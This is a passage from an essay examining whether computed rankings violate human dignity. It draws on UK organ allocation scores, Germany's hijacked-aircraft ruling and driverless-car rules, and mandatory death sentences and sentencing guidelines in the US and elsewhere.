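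In March 2023 a points system replaced it. Up to 25 of the 100 points depend on how soon the patient is likely to die without a transplant, and up to 25 on expected survival over five years with one. Patients under 18 get 20. Up to 15 go to people whose blood group, height or immune system makes a match hard to find, 5 go to anyone who has previously donated an organ, and up to 10 depend on how easily the lungs can reach the patient. Statistical models still produce the two survival predictions, but a committee chose how much each should count and can defend that choice in public. Patients with blood group O soon turned out to be getting too few lungs, so officials raised the points for blood group that September.

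American hospitals can also ask for an exception. For livers, *Further Enhancements to the National Liver Review Board*, from the national transplant network (OPTN), describes a board that considers requests for a different priority score. A hospital can appeal if the board refuses.

### What a learned model adds to a written rule

The committee that wrote Pittsburgh's triage rules can explain why a bus driver gets a point. For the transplant score, people decided to rank patients by benefit, to measure that benefit over five years and to include age, but the weights came from the data. Nobody at NHS Blood and Transplant decided that Alan should come before an equally ill woman of 34. This looks like a serious loss to anyone who thinks a person should take responsibility for each reason for letting someone die.

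The loss is smaller than it may seem, however, because people can still change the weights. The committee that removed the weight for hospital stays could have removed the one for age. Once officials know that a score favours older patients and keep using it, they have chosen that preference as surely as if they had written it down, and Sophie can hold them responsible. Until they know, the right complaint is that they were negligent in not checking, which concerns accuracy and fairness more than dignity.

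Explanation is more plausibly a matter of dignity. If people have dignity because they can understand and act on reasons, as Kant thought, then a patient who may die for lack of a liver can expect an explanation that she could assess and dispute, which "the computer ranked you fourteenth" does not give her. Sophie's doctor could add that, by the model's estimate, she would survive for 861 days without a transplant and Alan for only 263. But to explain why age makes so much difference, the doctor would have to describe the five-year limit and the weaknesses of the waiting-list records, which took specialists years to work out.

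A written criterion can be much simpler than a computed score, as the UK's rule for donated hearts shows. When an adult heart became available, children used to come behind adults in the queue, and they waited five times as long. According to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026), NHS Blood and Transplant announced on 2 December 2026 that children would get much higher priority from the following week, after pressure from doctors and families. A parent could understand the old rule in one sentence and say what was wrong with it. The liver policy doesn't state that older patients come first, so researchers had to run the model on hundreds of people to find that pattern.

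Still, the liver score is a fairly transparent learned model. It has 22 inputs, and anyone with the weights can recalculate a result, though that would not help much with a system that has millions of weights. The doctors it replaced did not always explain their decisions either. Segal, in *Can algorithms make the rationing of care more equitable and just?*, points out that most patients never learn that a doctor has rationed their care. If a patient's dignity requires an explanation, an unexplained decision violates it whether a doctor or a machine makes it.

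Sophie's hospital can correct a wrong blood test, but for years she had no established way to argue that the score itself misjudged people like her. PSC Support therefore called for an immediate appeals process and for patients to be able to see their scores. Her complaint resembles the one English courts recognise when a health authority refuses a drug without considering exceptions. It fits the version of the dignity objection that demands individualised consideration, but meeting it does not require a human to do the initial ranking. An American hospital can challenge a computed score before a board of people, and Segal thinks a computer system could have appeals built in from the start. An appeal would rarely come in time for a particular liver, but it could change Sophie's place before the next one if she is still alive.

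The last difference is scale, because a national score repeats the same mistake everywhere. When doctors at seven centres chose by their own judgment, their mistakes probably differed, and a patient whom one centre undervalued might have done better at another. In September 2019 an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally introduced an untested change into the liver scheme, and for eight days it altered how many patients appeared on the lists.

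But written rules can repeat mistakes just as widely. *Using automated decision-making (ADM) to allocate COVID-19 vaccinations?* (Lünich and Kieslich, 2021) describes how Bavaria booked appointments for people over 80 together with younger people at high risk. The software used a rule that someone had written rather than fitted to data. It ranked everyone by age and gave each younger person a random age between 80 and 100. An actual 80-year-old therefore ranked behind almost all of them, and few people of that age got appointments.

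Repetition makes an error more harmful and often less fair, since the same group keeps losing, but it does not change the kind of wrong done to any one patient. If Sophie's own doctor had underestimated her need, she would still have lost the liver. Repetition even has an advantage, because researchers could find the age effect by running the liver score on old records, but nobody can rerun the decisions that surgeons made before 2018.

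Segal draws a stronger conclusion from consistency. He imagines an emergency department with one scanner and two patients, one with a suspected stroke and the other with a suspected brain haemorrhage. Each doctor may exaggerate to get their own patient scanned first, and the result can depend on who is on duty. An algorithm would treat like cases alike. Segal admits that his argument assumes the technology predicts well enough, and he would not rely on it until it has matured. The liver scheme supports his caution, since it applied the same criteria to everyone and still ranked many young people too low if years of life are what matters.

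The scheme is still awkward for defenders of the dignity objection. Patients with much to lose have studied it, organised against it and told officials what was wrong. PSC Support asked for a better, visible score and a right of appeal. It also wanted doctors to keep choosing recipients for the livers outside the scheme until a new score had proved fair. It did not say that being ranked by a computer was degrading in itself. Its silence on this point is better evidence against the objection than the general public's tolerance of a system it knows little about, although people who urgently need a liver may have more pressing objections.

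### Whether people feel disrespected

Experiments have tested more directly how people react to human and automated deciders. In *Medical AI and human dignity* (2022), the philosopher Paul Formosa and colleagues asked participants to imagine being a patient. The eight versions of the scenario varied the type of decision (a diagnosis or an allocation of scarce medical resources), who made it (a person or an AI system), and the result for the patient (good or bad).

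Participants generally preferred human deciders and good results, and they saw the AI system as dehumanising. In diagnosis, whether people felt they had been treated with respect and dignity depended more on who decided than on the result, but in resource allocation, the setting closest to liver transplants, it depended more on the result.

Lünich and Kieslich told 1,602 people in Germany that either human officials or an automated system had given vaccine priority to either teachers or prisoners, and asked how legitimate the decision was. People found it less legitimate when it favoured the group they would not have chosen. This effect did not differ detectably between human and automated deciders, and trusting the decider did not reduce it. But the scenario concerned whole groups, and no participant stood to lose a vaccine, so the study is weak evidence of how Sophie would feel.

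In a small British survey reported by Max Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues in 2023, 69% of 172 people found it acceptable to use AI in allocating livers. Respondents cared more about accuracy, impartiality and consistency than about empathy, although some worried that medicine would become less human. By contrast, autonomous weapons came last in Jungherr and colleagues' survey on military uses of AI. The two surveys asked different questions of different people, but their results fit the idea that many people distinguish between a machine that allocates a scarce treatment and one that kills.

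None of this settles whether a machine's decision is disrespectful, because people can misjudge whether they have been treated with respect. A patient may feel disrespected after losing a fair lottery, even though nobody has wronged them. Disabled patients may go home grateful to a charming surgeon who has quietly moved them down the list, even though the surgeon has treated them with contempt. In Formosa's experiment, the outcome affected how respectful the treatment seemed, but a patient's liking the outcome doesn't make the decision more respectful.

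Feelings also matter, since some acts, like refusing to shake someone's hand, are insulting largely because people understand them that way. If nearly everyone in a society took a computed ranking as a sign that their lives did not matter, officials who knew this would have a reason to avoid it, or at least to have a doctor explain the result in person. But such an insult depends on custom and could fade as people got used to the practice. Heyns thought that death by algorithm wronged its victims whatever they or anyone else felt about it, so surveys cannot confirm or refute his claim.

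## Germany's hijacked-aircraft ruling and its rules for self-driving cars

When a hospital gives one patient the last ventilator or liver, the patient who goes without it dies of an illness. In 2006 Germany's highest court considered whether the state may itself kill innocent people to save a larger number, and based its answer on human dignity.

The case arose from the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a much smaller incident in Frankfurt. On 5 January 2003 an armed man hijacked a light aircraft, circled over the banking district and threatened to fly into the European Central Bank's tower unless he could make a phone call to the United States. Police evacuated the city centre while fighter jets followed him. After half an hour it was clear that he was confused and acting alone, and he landed without resisting arrest.

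The German parliament then passed the Aviation Security Act, which came into force in January 2005. Section 14(3) let the armed forces shoot down an aircraft if someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop it. Only the defence minister, or the minister's deputy in the cabinet, could give the order. Four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain, all of whom often flew, challenged the provision, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006). The court agreed that they could bring the challenge before the provision was used against a plane they were on.

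The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* declared section 14(3) void, partly on the technical ground that the constitution does not let the federal government use military weapons inside Germany to deal with disasters. That ground was sufficient, but the court also relied on human dignity. As Lepsius explains in *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft*, this mattered because Parliament could have removed the technical obstacle by amending the constitution, but no amendment may touch human dignity.

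### Passengers as objects

German law protects dignity more strictly than life. Parliament may limit the right to life if it has a good enough reason, so if the judges had considered only that right, they might have had to weigh the passengers against the people on the ground. No reason can justify limiting dignity, so an act that violates it is unconstitutional however many lives it saves.

The judges held that shooting down a hijacked airliner would violate the dignity of its passengers and crew. The hijackers have already treated these people as objects by taking control of their lives. The state would do so again by killing them as a means of saving others, when they cannot escape or influence the decision.

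The judges thought it irrelevant that the passengers would probably die within minutes anyway, because the constitution protects a life regardless of how much of it is left. They also doubted that officials could know the passengers were doomed. A pilots' association had told them that fighter crews learn little from flying alongside a hijacked plane, and that the hijackers' aims usually remain speculation until the end. Lepsius adds that airliners often lose radio contact, so a minister who acted on suspicion could easily shoot down a harmless one. Better sensors might remove this doubt but not the constitutional objection, since the judges thought a doomed passenger had the same claim to respect as anyone else.

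The judges rejected the argument that anyone who boards a plane accepts the possibility of being shot down, calling it an "entirely preposterous fiction". They were just as dismissive of the idea that the passengers had become part of the weapon, which they thought denied that the victims were human beings. Otto Schily, then the interior minister, had argued that the state must protect the people on the ground. The judges accepted that duty but held that the state may fulfil it only by constitutional means.

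The judges left open one possible justification, that citizens must sometimes give up their lives to save the state from destruction. They did not need to decide this because section 14(3) dealt with crimes and accidents that did not threaten the state's existence.

The judges took a different view of a plane with only hijackers aboard. In their view, shooting it down does not reduce the hijackers to objects, because it holds them responsible for what they have chosen to do. The hijackers can end the danger at any time by turning away.

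A minister who understood what death is would have given the order and a human pilot would have fired, with no machine involved. Either person could have been moved by pity for the passengers. The judges still found a violation of dignity, so having a human decide is not enough to prevent one. Their reasoning has much in common with the complaint that machines treat people as objects, but it does not support the idea that the wrong lies in a machine's ignorance of death or inability to show mercy.

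The ruling gives some support to another part of the dignity objection, Heyns's complaint that programmers decide to kill in the abstract. The judges ruled only that parliament could not approve such killings beforehand. They did not say whether a minister who gave the order anyway would be guilty of a crime. Lepsius describes the ruling as denying parliament the right to make tragic choices, so that whoever has to act cannot rely on the law's permission.

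### The people under the plane

When the air force shoots down a plane, the debris could kill people below, whom the state must also protect. The judges acknowledged this when they discussed planes carrying only attackers, but they did not treat it as a reason to reject the provision. The minister would have to consider the danger in each case. Witnesses had told the Court that pilots should not fire if debris was certain to injure people in a densely populated area. The judges did not say how much risk short of certainty would be acceptable.

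Suppose hijackers are flying an otherwise empty plane towards a power station. If the air force shoots it down, debris will fall on a suburb of 5,000 people and give each of them a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying. On average, one person will be killed. Now suppose the debris will fall harmlessly into the sea, but a kidnapped flight attendant is on board and will die if the plane is shot down. Section 14(3) was void for both cases because of the limits on using military weapons inside Germany. But the judges' reasoning about dignity rules out firing only in the second case. Under that reasoning, a minister with valid legal authority could weigh the danger to the suburb in the first.

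The obvious explanation is that firing kills the flight attendant but only exposes the residents to risk. Each resident will almost certainly survive, and the pilot may be able to reduce the danger to them by waiting until the plane is over fields, whereas no successful attack can spare the flight attendant. But the distinction is one of degree. If the debris were sure to hit a farmhouse with one person inside, it would be odd to say that the pilot had merely exposed that person to a risk. This is presumably why the witnesses drew a line at certainty.

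Another explanation is that the state uses the flight attendant if it fires, whereas if it holds fire it merely fails to save people near the power station. A familiar medical example shows the appeal of this distinction. A surgeon who kills a healthy visitor to give her organs to five dying patients uses her, while one who leaves her alone lets the five die without using anyone.

The passengers on a hijacked plane do not fit this pattern neatly. Unlike the surgeon, who needs the visitor's body, the minister does not need the passengers. If they could all parachute to safety before the missile hit, the rescue would work just as well, and the minister would welcome their escape. In this narrow sense, their deaths are a side effect of destroying the plane, as a death from falling debris would be.

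A defender of the judgment needs a wider idea of using people. In a case the philosopher Philippa Foot discussed in 1967, a large man is stuck in the mouth of a cave that is filling with water, and the people trapped behind him have a stick of dynamite. They want only the space he occupies, but it would be absurd for them to call his death a mere side effect of blowing him up. Destroying the plane and killing its passengers are just as closely connected. On this wider view, attacking something with people inside for the benefit of others, knowing that those inside cannot survive, violates their dignity. Falling debris that might hit someone on the ground is different, because the attack can succeed without harming anyone below.

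It also does not follow that failing to save people is always acceptable. Fred, in Norcross's example, did not use anyone when he walked past the drowning baby, but he was still wrong to do it. The state owes protection to the people near the power station too, and must evacuate them if it can.

### The 2017 rules for driverless cars

Ten years after the judgment, the German transport minister appointed a commission to draw up ethical rules for automated cars. Its chair, Udo Di Fabio, was a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), set out twenty rules, mainly for vehicles that can drive themselves without human help.

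The commission wanted the state to license automated cars only if they caused less harm than human drivers, but it thought introducing such cars might even be a moral duty. It objected more to forcing everybody to use them, which it feared could degrade a person to "a mere network element".

If a crash is unavoidable, the car must hit property or an animal rather than a person. The commission realised that this rule could go wrong, for example if the car struck a fuel tanker and caused an oil spill. It adopted the rule anyway because engineers could build it into a car and it would reduce injuries in most cases.

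For choices between people, the commission prohibited any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also prohibited "offsetting" victims, by which it meant sacrificing one person to save several others. Yet it added that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", provided that people who create traffic risks do not sacrifice people who have no part in them.

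These rules seem to conflict. Suppose a driverless car's brakes fail as it approaches three people on a crossing, and it can avoid them only by mounting the pavement, where Lena is standing. A program that minimised the number of injuries would steer into Lena, but the ban on offsetting seems to forbid this.

The commission knew of the 2006 judgment and tried to explain why programming a car was different. When the minister orders an attack on a plane, the people who will die are already on board, whereas nobody knows whom a car's program will harm when engineers write it. A program that reduces the risk to every road user equally is also in the interest of those it later kills, which is an ex ante justification like the one for speed limits. The commission compared such programming to compulsory vaccination, which protects everyone from infection but will cause serious side effects in a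 few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

Even so, the commission would not let a car kill one person to save several. It held that any killing by an autonomous vehicle is a wrong, though the manufacturer is not always liable. It compared such a death to one caused by an airbag that inflates improperly, where the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonable to make the airbag safe. The members could not agree about cases in which several people are already in immediate danger and the car can affect only how many of them die, so they asked for more research.

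### What parliament put into law

The federal government welcomed the rules. In its August 2017 action plan, it promised a binding legal framework for unavoidable crashes (Bundesregierung 2017). Its three principles were that cars should avoid such situations where possible, put people before property, and never rank people by personal features. It did not include the ban on offsetting victims among these principles.

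Four years later, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) proposed letting driverless vehicles operate regularly on public roads, at first in approved areas. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, write that parliament hurried the bill through. The Bundestag, the lower house, passed it on 20 May 2021, and the upper house approved it eight days later.

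Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act now contains the rules on crashes (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*). A driverless vehicle needs an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If it cannot avoid harming something, it must give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one person's life or another's, it must not weight those lives by personal features.

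The Act does not mention the number of victims. A manufacturer could argue that "reducing harm" means hitting one person instead of three. A lawyer for Lena's family could reply that the constitution forbids weighing lives and an ordinary statute cannot change that. Hessel pointed to the same tension in his advice to the Bundestag on the bill, *Stellungnahme als Sachverständiger zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes* (2021). He noted that the commission's rules forbid weighing one life against another, yet apparently allow engineers to program a car to cause as few casualties as possible.

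Real cars seldom face a choice like the one between Lena and the people on the crossing, but they constantly face smaller ones. A car that gives a cyclist more room as it overtakes moves closer to oncoming traffic, which shifts a little risk from the cyclist to its own passengers. *Risk Management Core* (2023), an engineering paper on automated driving, interprets the commission's rules as prohibiting risk assessments based on dilemmas such as Lena's. It leaves open how society should deal with different combinations of risk, such as those involved in overtaking the cyclist.

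### A crash settled in advance

The commission's explanation depends on when people make the decision, but it compares the two cases at different stages. The commission considers the car's program before anyone knows who will be hurt, but the attack on the plane only after the passengers have boarded. When parliament passed the Aviation Security Act, nobody knew who would be on a hijacked plane either. And once the car's cameras have detected Lena, she is as much a particular person as any passenger, and the program has already determined what will happen to her.

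The ex ante argument would also support shooting down hijacked airliners. Suppose a hijacked plane carries 100 passengers towards a building with 1,000 people inside. All 1,100 will die unless the air force shoots the plane down, which would kill only the 100 passengers, who would have died anyway. Before anyone knows who will be where, a law that allows the air force to fire improves most people's chances of survival. Yet the judges rejected the law itself, not just a particular order under it.

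Neither the law nor cars that minimise casualties would reduce everybody's risk equally. Passengers gain nothing from the attack, and the law might even put frequent flyers who live far from any likely target in more danger, because the air force could shoot down their plane by mistake. If 100 crashes are all like Lena's, cars that stay on course will kill 300 people on crossings and cars that swerve will kill 100 on pavements. Swerving saves 200 lives, but it puts someone who usually walks alone on the pavement in more danger. The program would reduce everyone's risk equally only if everyone were equally likely to be in each position.

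The commission's comparisons do not solve the problem. The airbag in its example malfunctions, whereas a car that steers into Lena does what its engineers intended. A vaccine's side effects do not help anyone else, and no doctor directs them at one child to spare three others.

Timing doesn't seem to explain the difference. If parliament had replaced the defence minister with an automatic missile battery that fired whenever the conditions of section 14(3) were met, every human decision would have come before anyone knew who the passengers were. It is hard to believe the judges would have found this more respectful of the people on board.

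The commission's rules fit together better if the test is whether the car sends danger towards someone who would otherwise be safe. Engineers may program it to brake early, keep its distance and slow down near schools, which reduces injuries without sacrificing anyone, but they may not make it swerve into Lena. If a skidding car is bound to hit either one person or two, and all three are equally at risk to begin with, choosing the one seems much less like a sacrifice. The commission could not agree on roughly this case. Its doubts are understandable, since the passengers of a hijacked plane are already in danger and the judges still would not let the state kill them. But a missile adds a new threat to those passengers, while a skidding car that changes direction adds none.

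Even on this interpretation, the commission was uneasy that the program decides the outcome in advance. It imagined a driver on a hillside road who must either go over the cliff or risk killing several children playing in the road. In a driverless car, a programmer has already made this choice, perhaps correctly, but for somebody else and without knowing the situation. The commission feared that people would no longer govern their own actions in matters of life and death. This is a reasonable worry about the person in the car, who loses the chance to choose self-sacrifice. It does not explain why the children would be worse off, since they would have no say in a human driver's choice either.

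However, German law treats a sudden decision differently from a planned one. The commission pointed out that a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may not be blameworthy, because a court can consider the pressure of the moment. A programmer has months to think, so someone who writes a program to kill Lena has less excuse than a driver who swerves into her. But unlike a driver with half a second to react, a programmer can ask for advice, test the consequences and publish the rule so that others can object to it.

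### Absolute dignity and permitted automation

Critics of the dignity objection can point out that under German law, automation does not in itself violate dignity. A minister may not kill 100 passengers to save 1,000 people, even after careful thought, but a driverless car may carry people through a city and determine how to brake and steer in a crash. The Road Traffic Act does require a human supervisor who can switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre, but that person need not watch it all the time and could hardly intervene in a crash. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the vehicle must not carry it out and must bring itself to a safe stop, so Parliament did not think dignity required the human to be able to overrule the vehicle in that case.

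Defenders of the dignity objection can reply that in 2006 Germany's highest court took dignity as seriously as they do. It required letting more people die to avoid wronging a few, which critics often suggest no sensible society would do. When the court later allowed doctors to rank patients for ventilators, it repeated that dignity forbids weighing life against life. Heyns's distinction between cars and weapons also still stands. The 2021 law shows only what parliament believed dignity allows, and the court had already rejected parliament's 2004 view that dignity allowed the air force to shoot down airliners.

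## Mandatory death sentences and sentencing guidelines

Unlike the passengers in Germany's hijacking case, a convicted murderer has done wrong. Even so, courts in the United States, India, Kenya and several other countries have ruled that the state may not execute a murderer under a rule that considers only the crime. Heyns based part of his argument about autonomous weapons on a comparison with such mandatory death sentences. American courts do allow formulas and fixed terms for prison sentences, so the strength of that comparison depends largely on why they treat death differently.

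### From an offence to a number of months

Federal judges in the United States begin sentencing by looking up a range of months in prison in a table. The table, in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), has 43 rows for the seriousness of the offence and six columns for the defendant's criminal record.

A man robs a shop, waves a gun at the cashier and later pleads guilty. Under the guidelines, robbery starts at offense level 20, and brandishing a firearm adds 5. The judge may take off 2 if the man accepts responsibility, which leaves level 23. His earlier convictions give him five criminal history points, which puts him in Category III. The sentencing range for level 23 and Category III is 57 to 71 months. With a clean record, his range would be 46 to 57 months.

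Under the scale in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's 2025 overview, either firing the gun instead of waving it or refusing to accept responsibility would raise his offense level by two, bringing the range to 70 to 87 months. The judge has to decide whether he has really accepted responsibility, but once the inputs are settled, the judge only has to add up the levels.

Congress created the Commission in 1984 because judges were giving very different sentences to similar offenders. Its ranges bound judges in most cases from 1987 until the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Booker* in January 2005. A jury had convicted Freddie Booker of a crack cocaine offence for which the range went up to 262 months, or just under 22 years. The judge gave him 30 years after finding, without the jury, that he had possessed far more of the drug and had obstructed justice. The Congressional Research Service's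 *The Federal Sentencing Process* explains that the Court objected to judges raising sentences based on facts that a jury had not found and the defendant had not admitted.

The Court solved this by making the guidelines advisory. Four justices would have kept them binding and let juries find the facts, so the dispute was about the right to a jury, not whether calculating a sentence by formula violates a defendant's dignity.

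Judges must still calculate the range, but they may sentence outside it if the result is reasonable. Until 2025 the process had three steps: calculate the range, consider the manual's grounds for departing from it, and weigh the wider factors Congress had set out by statute. Judges had largely abandoned the second step, and the National Law Review reports departures in only 4% of sentencings. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025), judges preferred the statutory factors, which cover more about the defendant.

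The amendments that took effect on 1 November 2025 removed the middle step, but the U.S. Sentencing Commission stressed that judges could still consider the facts behind the old departures. The Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), which take effect on 1 November 2026, delete 26 of the manual's 298 adjustments for particular offences because no judge had applied them in five years.

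None of this makes fixed prison terms unlawful. Congress and the states set many mandatory minimums, which usually bind the judge regardless of the guideline range. In 1991 the Supreme Court upheld a mandatory sentence of life without parole for Ronald Harmelin, who had no earlier felony conviction, for possessing 672 grams of cocaine. But in 2012 the Court barred mandatory life without parole for offenders under 18, and Law360's *Key State Criminal Law Rulings So Far In 2026* (2026) reports that state supreme courts have restricted it for felony murder, a killing in the course of another serious crime.

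### The lookout in the car

On 3 June 1974 four men robbed a convenience store in North Carolina. One of them, James Woodson, had been drinking heavily. According to the prosecution's own evidence, Luby Waxton hit him in the face and threatened to kill him to make him come along. Woodson waited in the car as a lookout while, according to the prosecution, Waxton shot the cashier dead and Leonard Tucker carried out the money. Tucker testified against the others, pleaded guilty to lesser offences and received 20 to 30 years. Woodson insisted that he was innocent and went to trial. The jury found him guilty of first-degree murder, for which state law required a death sentence.

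That law required a death sentence for every premeditated killing and every killing during a robbery, rape, burglary or other felony. Jurors could need a good deal of judgment to decide whether the defendant was guilty, but once they convicted him of such a killing, the sentence followed without anyone deciding whether he should die.

North Carolina had deliberately taken the choice between death and prison away from juries. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the Supreme Court had struck down death sentences because juries had no standards to guide them, and a few people were sentenced to death for crimes that sent most others to prison. Ten states responded by making the death penalty mandatory for certain crimes.

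In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the death sentences of Woodson and Waxton by five votes to four. Two of the five, William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, thought every death sentence unconstitutional. The other three, Potter Stewart, Lewis Powell and John Paul Stevens, objected specifically to the sentence being mandatory.

These three justices argued partly from history. Mandatory death sentences were normal in 1791, but jurors often refused to convict when the sentence had to be death. In Washington, D.C., juries convicted in only 12 of 60 first-degree murder trials between 1953 and early 1960. By 1963 every American jurisdiction had given juries a choice of sentence. The justices expected jurors to go on acquitting guilty people under the new statutes, so that a defendant's life would depend on whether his jury was willing to break the law. In their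 view, North Carolina had only hidden the arbitrariness that *Furman* condemned.

Their remaining argument matters most for the dignity objection. They wrote that a process which ignores a person's character, record and circumstances leaves no room for compassion and treats people as "a faceless, undifferentiated mass". They based the duty to consider the individual on a respect for humanity that they found in the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The summary printed with the opinion describes this as respect for human dignity, and the phrase "the dignity of man" appears in the 1958 case they cited. They limited the duty to capital cases because death is final, and they thought considering the individual was merely good policy for prison sentences.

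Only people took part in Woodson's case. Jurors convicted him, a judge pronounced the sentence, and the legislators who wrote the rule knew what death is. The three justices still objected that nobody had considered whether he in particular should die. Their objection supports Heyns's demand for individualised consideration more directly than any hospital rule does. It also gives some support to the argument from mercy, because they wanted a sentencer to be able to act out of compassion, which NHS panels considering requests for exceptional funding are not allowed to do. But it offers little support for the view that the wrong lies in a machine's ignorance of death.

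### Two facts about Raymond Shuman

North Carolina's category was very broad, and a supporter of fixed sentences could reply that a narrower one would be fair. Nevada had a narrower one, which required a death sentence for any prisoner who committed murder while serving life without parole. In *Sumner v. Shuman* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court struck that rule down too, by six votes to three. By then a majority had adopted the requirement of individual consideration and held that a sentencer must listen to any mitigating evidence a defendant offers.

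Raymond Shuman had killed a fellow prisoner by burning him with a flammable liquid, apparently after a fight about opening a window. His conviction established only that he had committed murder in prison while serving life without parole. The majority thought these two facts were not enough to decide his sentence. Nevada also imposed life without parole for kidnapping and rape, and in Shuman's first case another man had fired the fatal shot while Shuman stayed in a car. The two facts also didn't show whether the prison killing was a single outburst in 15 years or the latest of many.

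A narrow rule can also result in a harsher sentence for the less culpable person. After a guard died in an Alabama prison riot, the man witnesses identified as the ringleader got 31 years. Johnny Harris, who said other prisoners had forced him to take part, got a mandatory death sentence because he was already serving life.

A lower court had pointed out that Nevada could give Shuman a proper hearing and sentence him to death again, and the Court did not hold that he deserved to live. On this view, Nevada had wronged him by denying him a proper hearing, even if the hearing would have changed nothing. Defenders of the dignity objection similarly think that letting an accurate machine choose who dies can wrong a person even when the machine chooses correctly.

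Justice Byron White argued in dissent that a legislature may decide once and for all, for a small class of murders, that no mitigating evidence could ever be enough to prevent a death sentence. If he were right about that class, the hearing would be pointless. But legislators could know this only if they could foresee every excuse, and Harris's case suggests that they cannot.

### Arbitrary juries

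Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting in *Woodson*, thought the ruling would bring back the arbitrariness that the states had tried to remove. He doubted that jurors' refusals to convict showed what society thought, because the unanimity requirement let one stubborn juror block a conviction. Ten states had recently chosen mandatory death sentences, which he took as better evidence of public values.

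Rehnquist also pointed out that on the same day the Court had approved Georgia's system, under which a jury could spare a murderer for no reason. Two people who had committed the same murder, on the same evidence, might now live or die depending on which state tried them. He agreed that death is irreversible, but thought this justified careful trials and appeals and had nothing to do with individual sentencing. In his view, the Court had nothing else to consider if Woodson was certainly guilty and death was a permissible punishment for his crime.

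This last argument doesn't account for how much a verdict leaves out. "First-degree murder" covered both the man who shot the cashier and the man who sat in the car after being beaten and threatened. Even a perfectly accurate trial would have convicted both of the same crime, so more accurate verdicts would not have captured the difference between them.

Rehnquist's worry about juries was better founded. In *McCleskey v. Kemp*, decided two months before *Shuman*, the Court considered a study of Georgia murder cases by the law professor David Baldus and his colleagues. After allowing for 39 other factors, they found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high for defendants who killed a white person as for those who killed a Black person. The Court assumed that the study was valid and upheld Warren McCleskey's death sentence by five votes to four.

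Juries in these cases could consider each defendant as an individual, yet the victim's race still seems to have affected which defendants died. A mandatory sentence would have kept that prejudice out of the jury's choice of sentence, but it could still have influenced prosecutors' decisions about whom to charge and with what. North Carolina's mandatory rule did not eliminate discretion. In Woodson's case, prosecutors accepted Tucker's plea to lesser offences but refused the same offer from Waxton.

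Harry Blackmun dissented in *Woodson* and later wrote the majority opinion in *Shuman*. Dissenting in *Callins v. Collins* in 1994, he argued that the Court required death sentences to be both consistent and fitted to the individual. Consistency calls for rules that limit the sentencer, while individual judgment requires freedom from those rules, and he no longer believed that any procedure could provide enough of both. He thought the Constitution demanded both, so he concluded that the state could not lawfully execute anyone. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed that the two demands conflict, but would have dropped individual judgment, which he thought the Constitution did not require.

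Blackmun's conclusion is a problem for anyone who cites *Woodson* as proof that human judgment protects dignity. A hearing gives the defendant something a fixed rule does not, but it also lets jurors weigh things that should not matter.

### Mandatory death sentences in other countries

In *Mithu v. State of Punjab* (1983), four years before the same result in *Shuman*, India's Supreme Court struck down a mandatory death sentence for murder by a prisoner serving life. In 2002 the Privy Council, a court in London that then heard final appeals from Belize, considered the case of Patrick Reyes, who had shot two neighbours after a dispute over a fence. It held that denying him the chance to argue against his execution was "to treat him as no human being should be treated".

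Courts in Malawi (2007), Uganda (2009) and Kenya (2017) also rejected mandatory death sentences, and Kenya's Supreme Court linked the chance to plead in mitigation directly to dignity. The United Nations Human Rights Committee stated in 2018 that such sentences are arbitrary if they leave courts no discretion. These decisions are not fully independent of each other, because judges borrow from other courts and the Death Penalty Project, a London organisation, helped to bring several of the cases. Still, the judges worked under different constitutions and reached much the same view of what a condemned person may claim.

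Other countries still have mandatory death sentences. Trinidad and Tobago has one for murder, which the Privy Council upheld in 2022 because the country's constitution protects older laws from this kind of challenge. Iran and Saudi Arabia have fixed death sentences for some crimes. In Singapore, trafficking more than 15 grams of pure heroin normally carries a mandatory death sentence. Prosecutors sometimes avoid it by charging a courier with trafficking 14.99 grams.

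Singapore also shows that the details of such a rule can determine whether someone is executed. Police arrested Yong Vui Kong, a 19-year-old courier, with 47 grams of heroin, and he lost a constitutional challenge to his death sentence in 2010. Parliament then allowed judges to spare couriers who had substantially helped the authorities or whose mental condition had reduced their responsibility. In 2013 Yong qualified because of his help, and a judge resentenced him to life in prison and caning. Malaysia went further in July 2023, when it began allowing judges to choose long prison terms for crimes that had carried a mandatory death sentence.

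Two places have recently moved in the opposite direction. The Florida Senate's *SB 4-C* (2025), which became law in February 2025, requires a death sentence for any "unauthorized alien" convicted of a capital felony. A citizen who commits the same crime still gets an individual sentencing hearing. The Miami Herald noted that the law goes further than an order by President Trump, which tells federal prosecutors to seek death in such cases but leaves the decision to a jury. In *Florida Lawmakers Pass Mandatory Death Penalty Bill* (2025), written about an earlier version, the Equal Justice Initiative pointed out the conflict with *Woodson*. The rule was still in the Florida Statutes in 2026.

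On 30 March 2026, Israel's parliament passed a law that makes death the default sentence for Palestinians convicted of deadly attacks in military courts (Reuters, 2026). The sentence is not strictly mandatory, because judges may depart from it in "special circumstances". The Jewish Virtual Library's *Understanding Israel's Death Penalty Law* notes that the criteria for these are undefined, and Amnesty International UK calls the sentences "effectively mandatory". According to the text quoted by JNS (2026), prosecutors need not request death, the judges need not be unanimous, and the military commander may not reduce the sentence.

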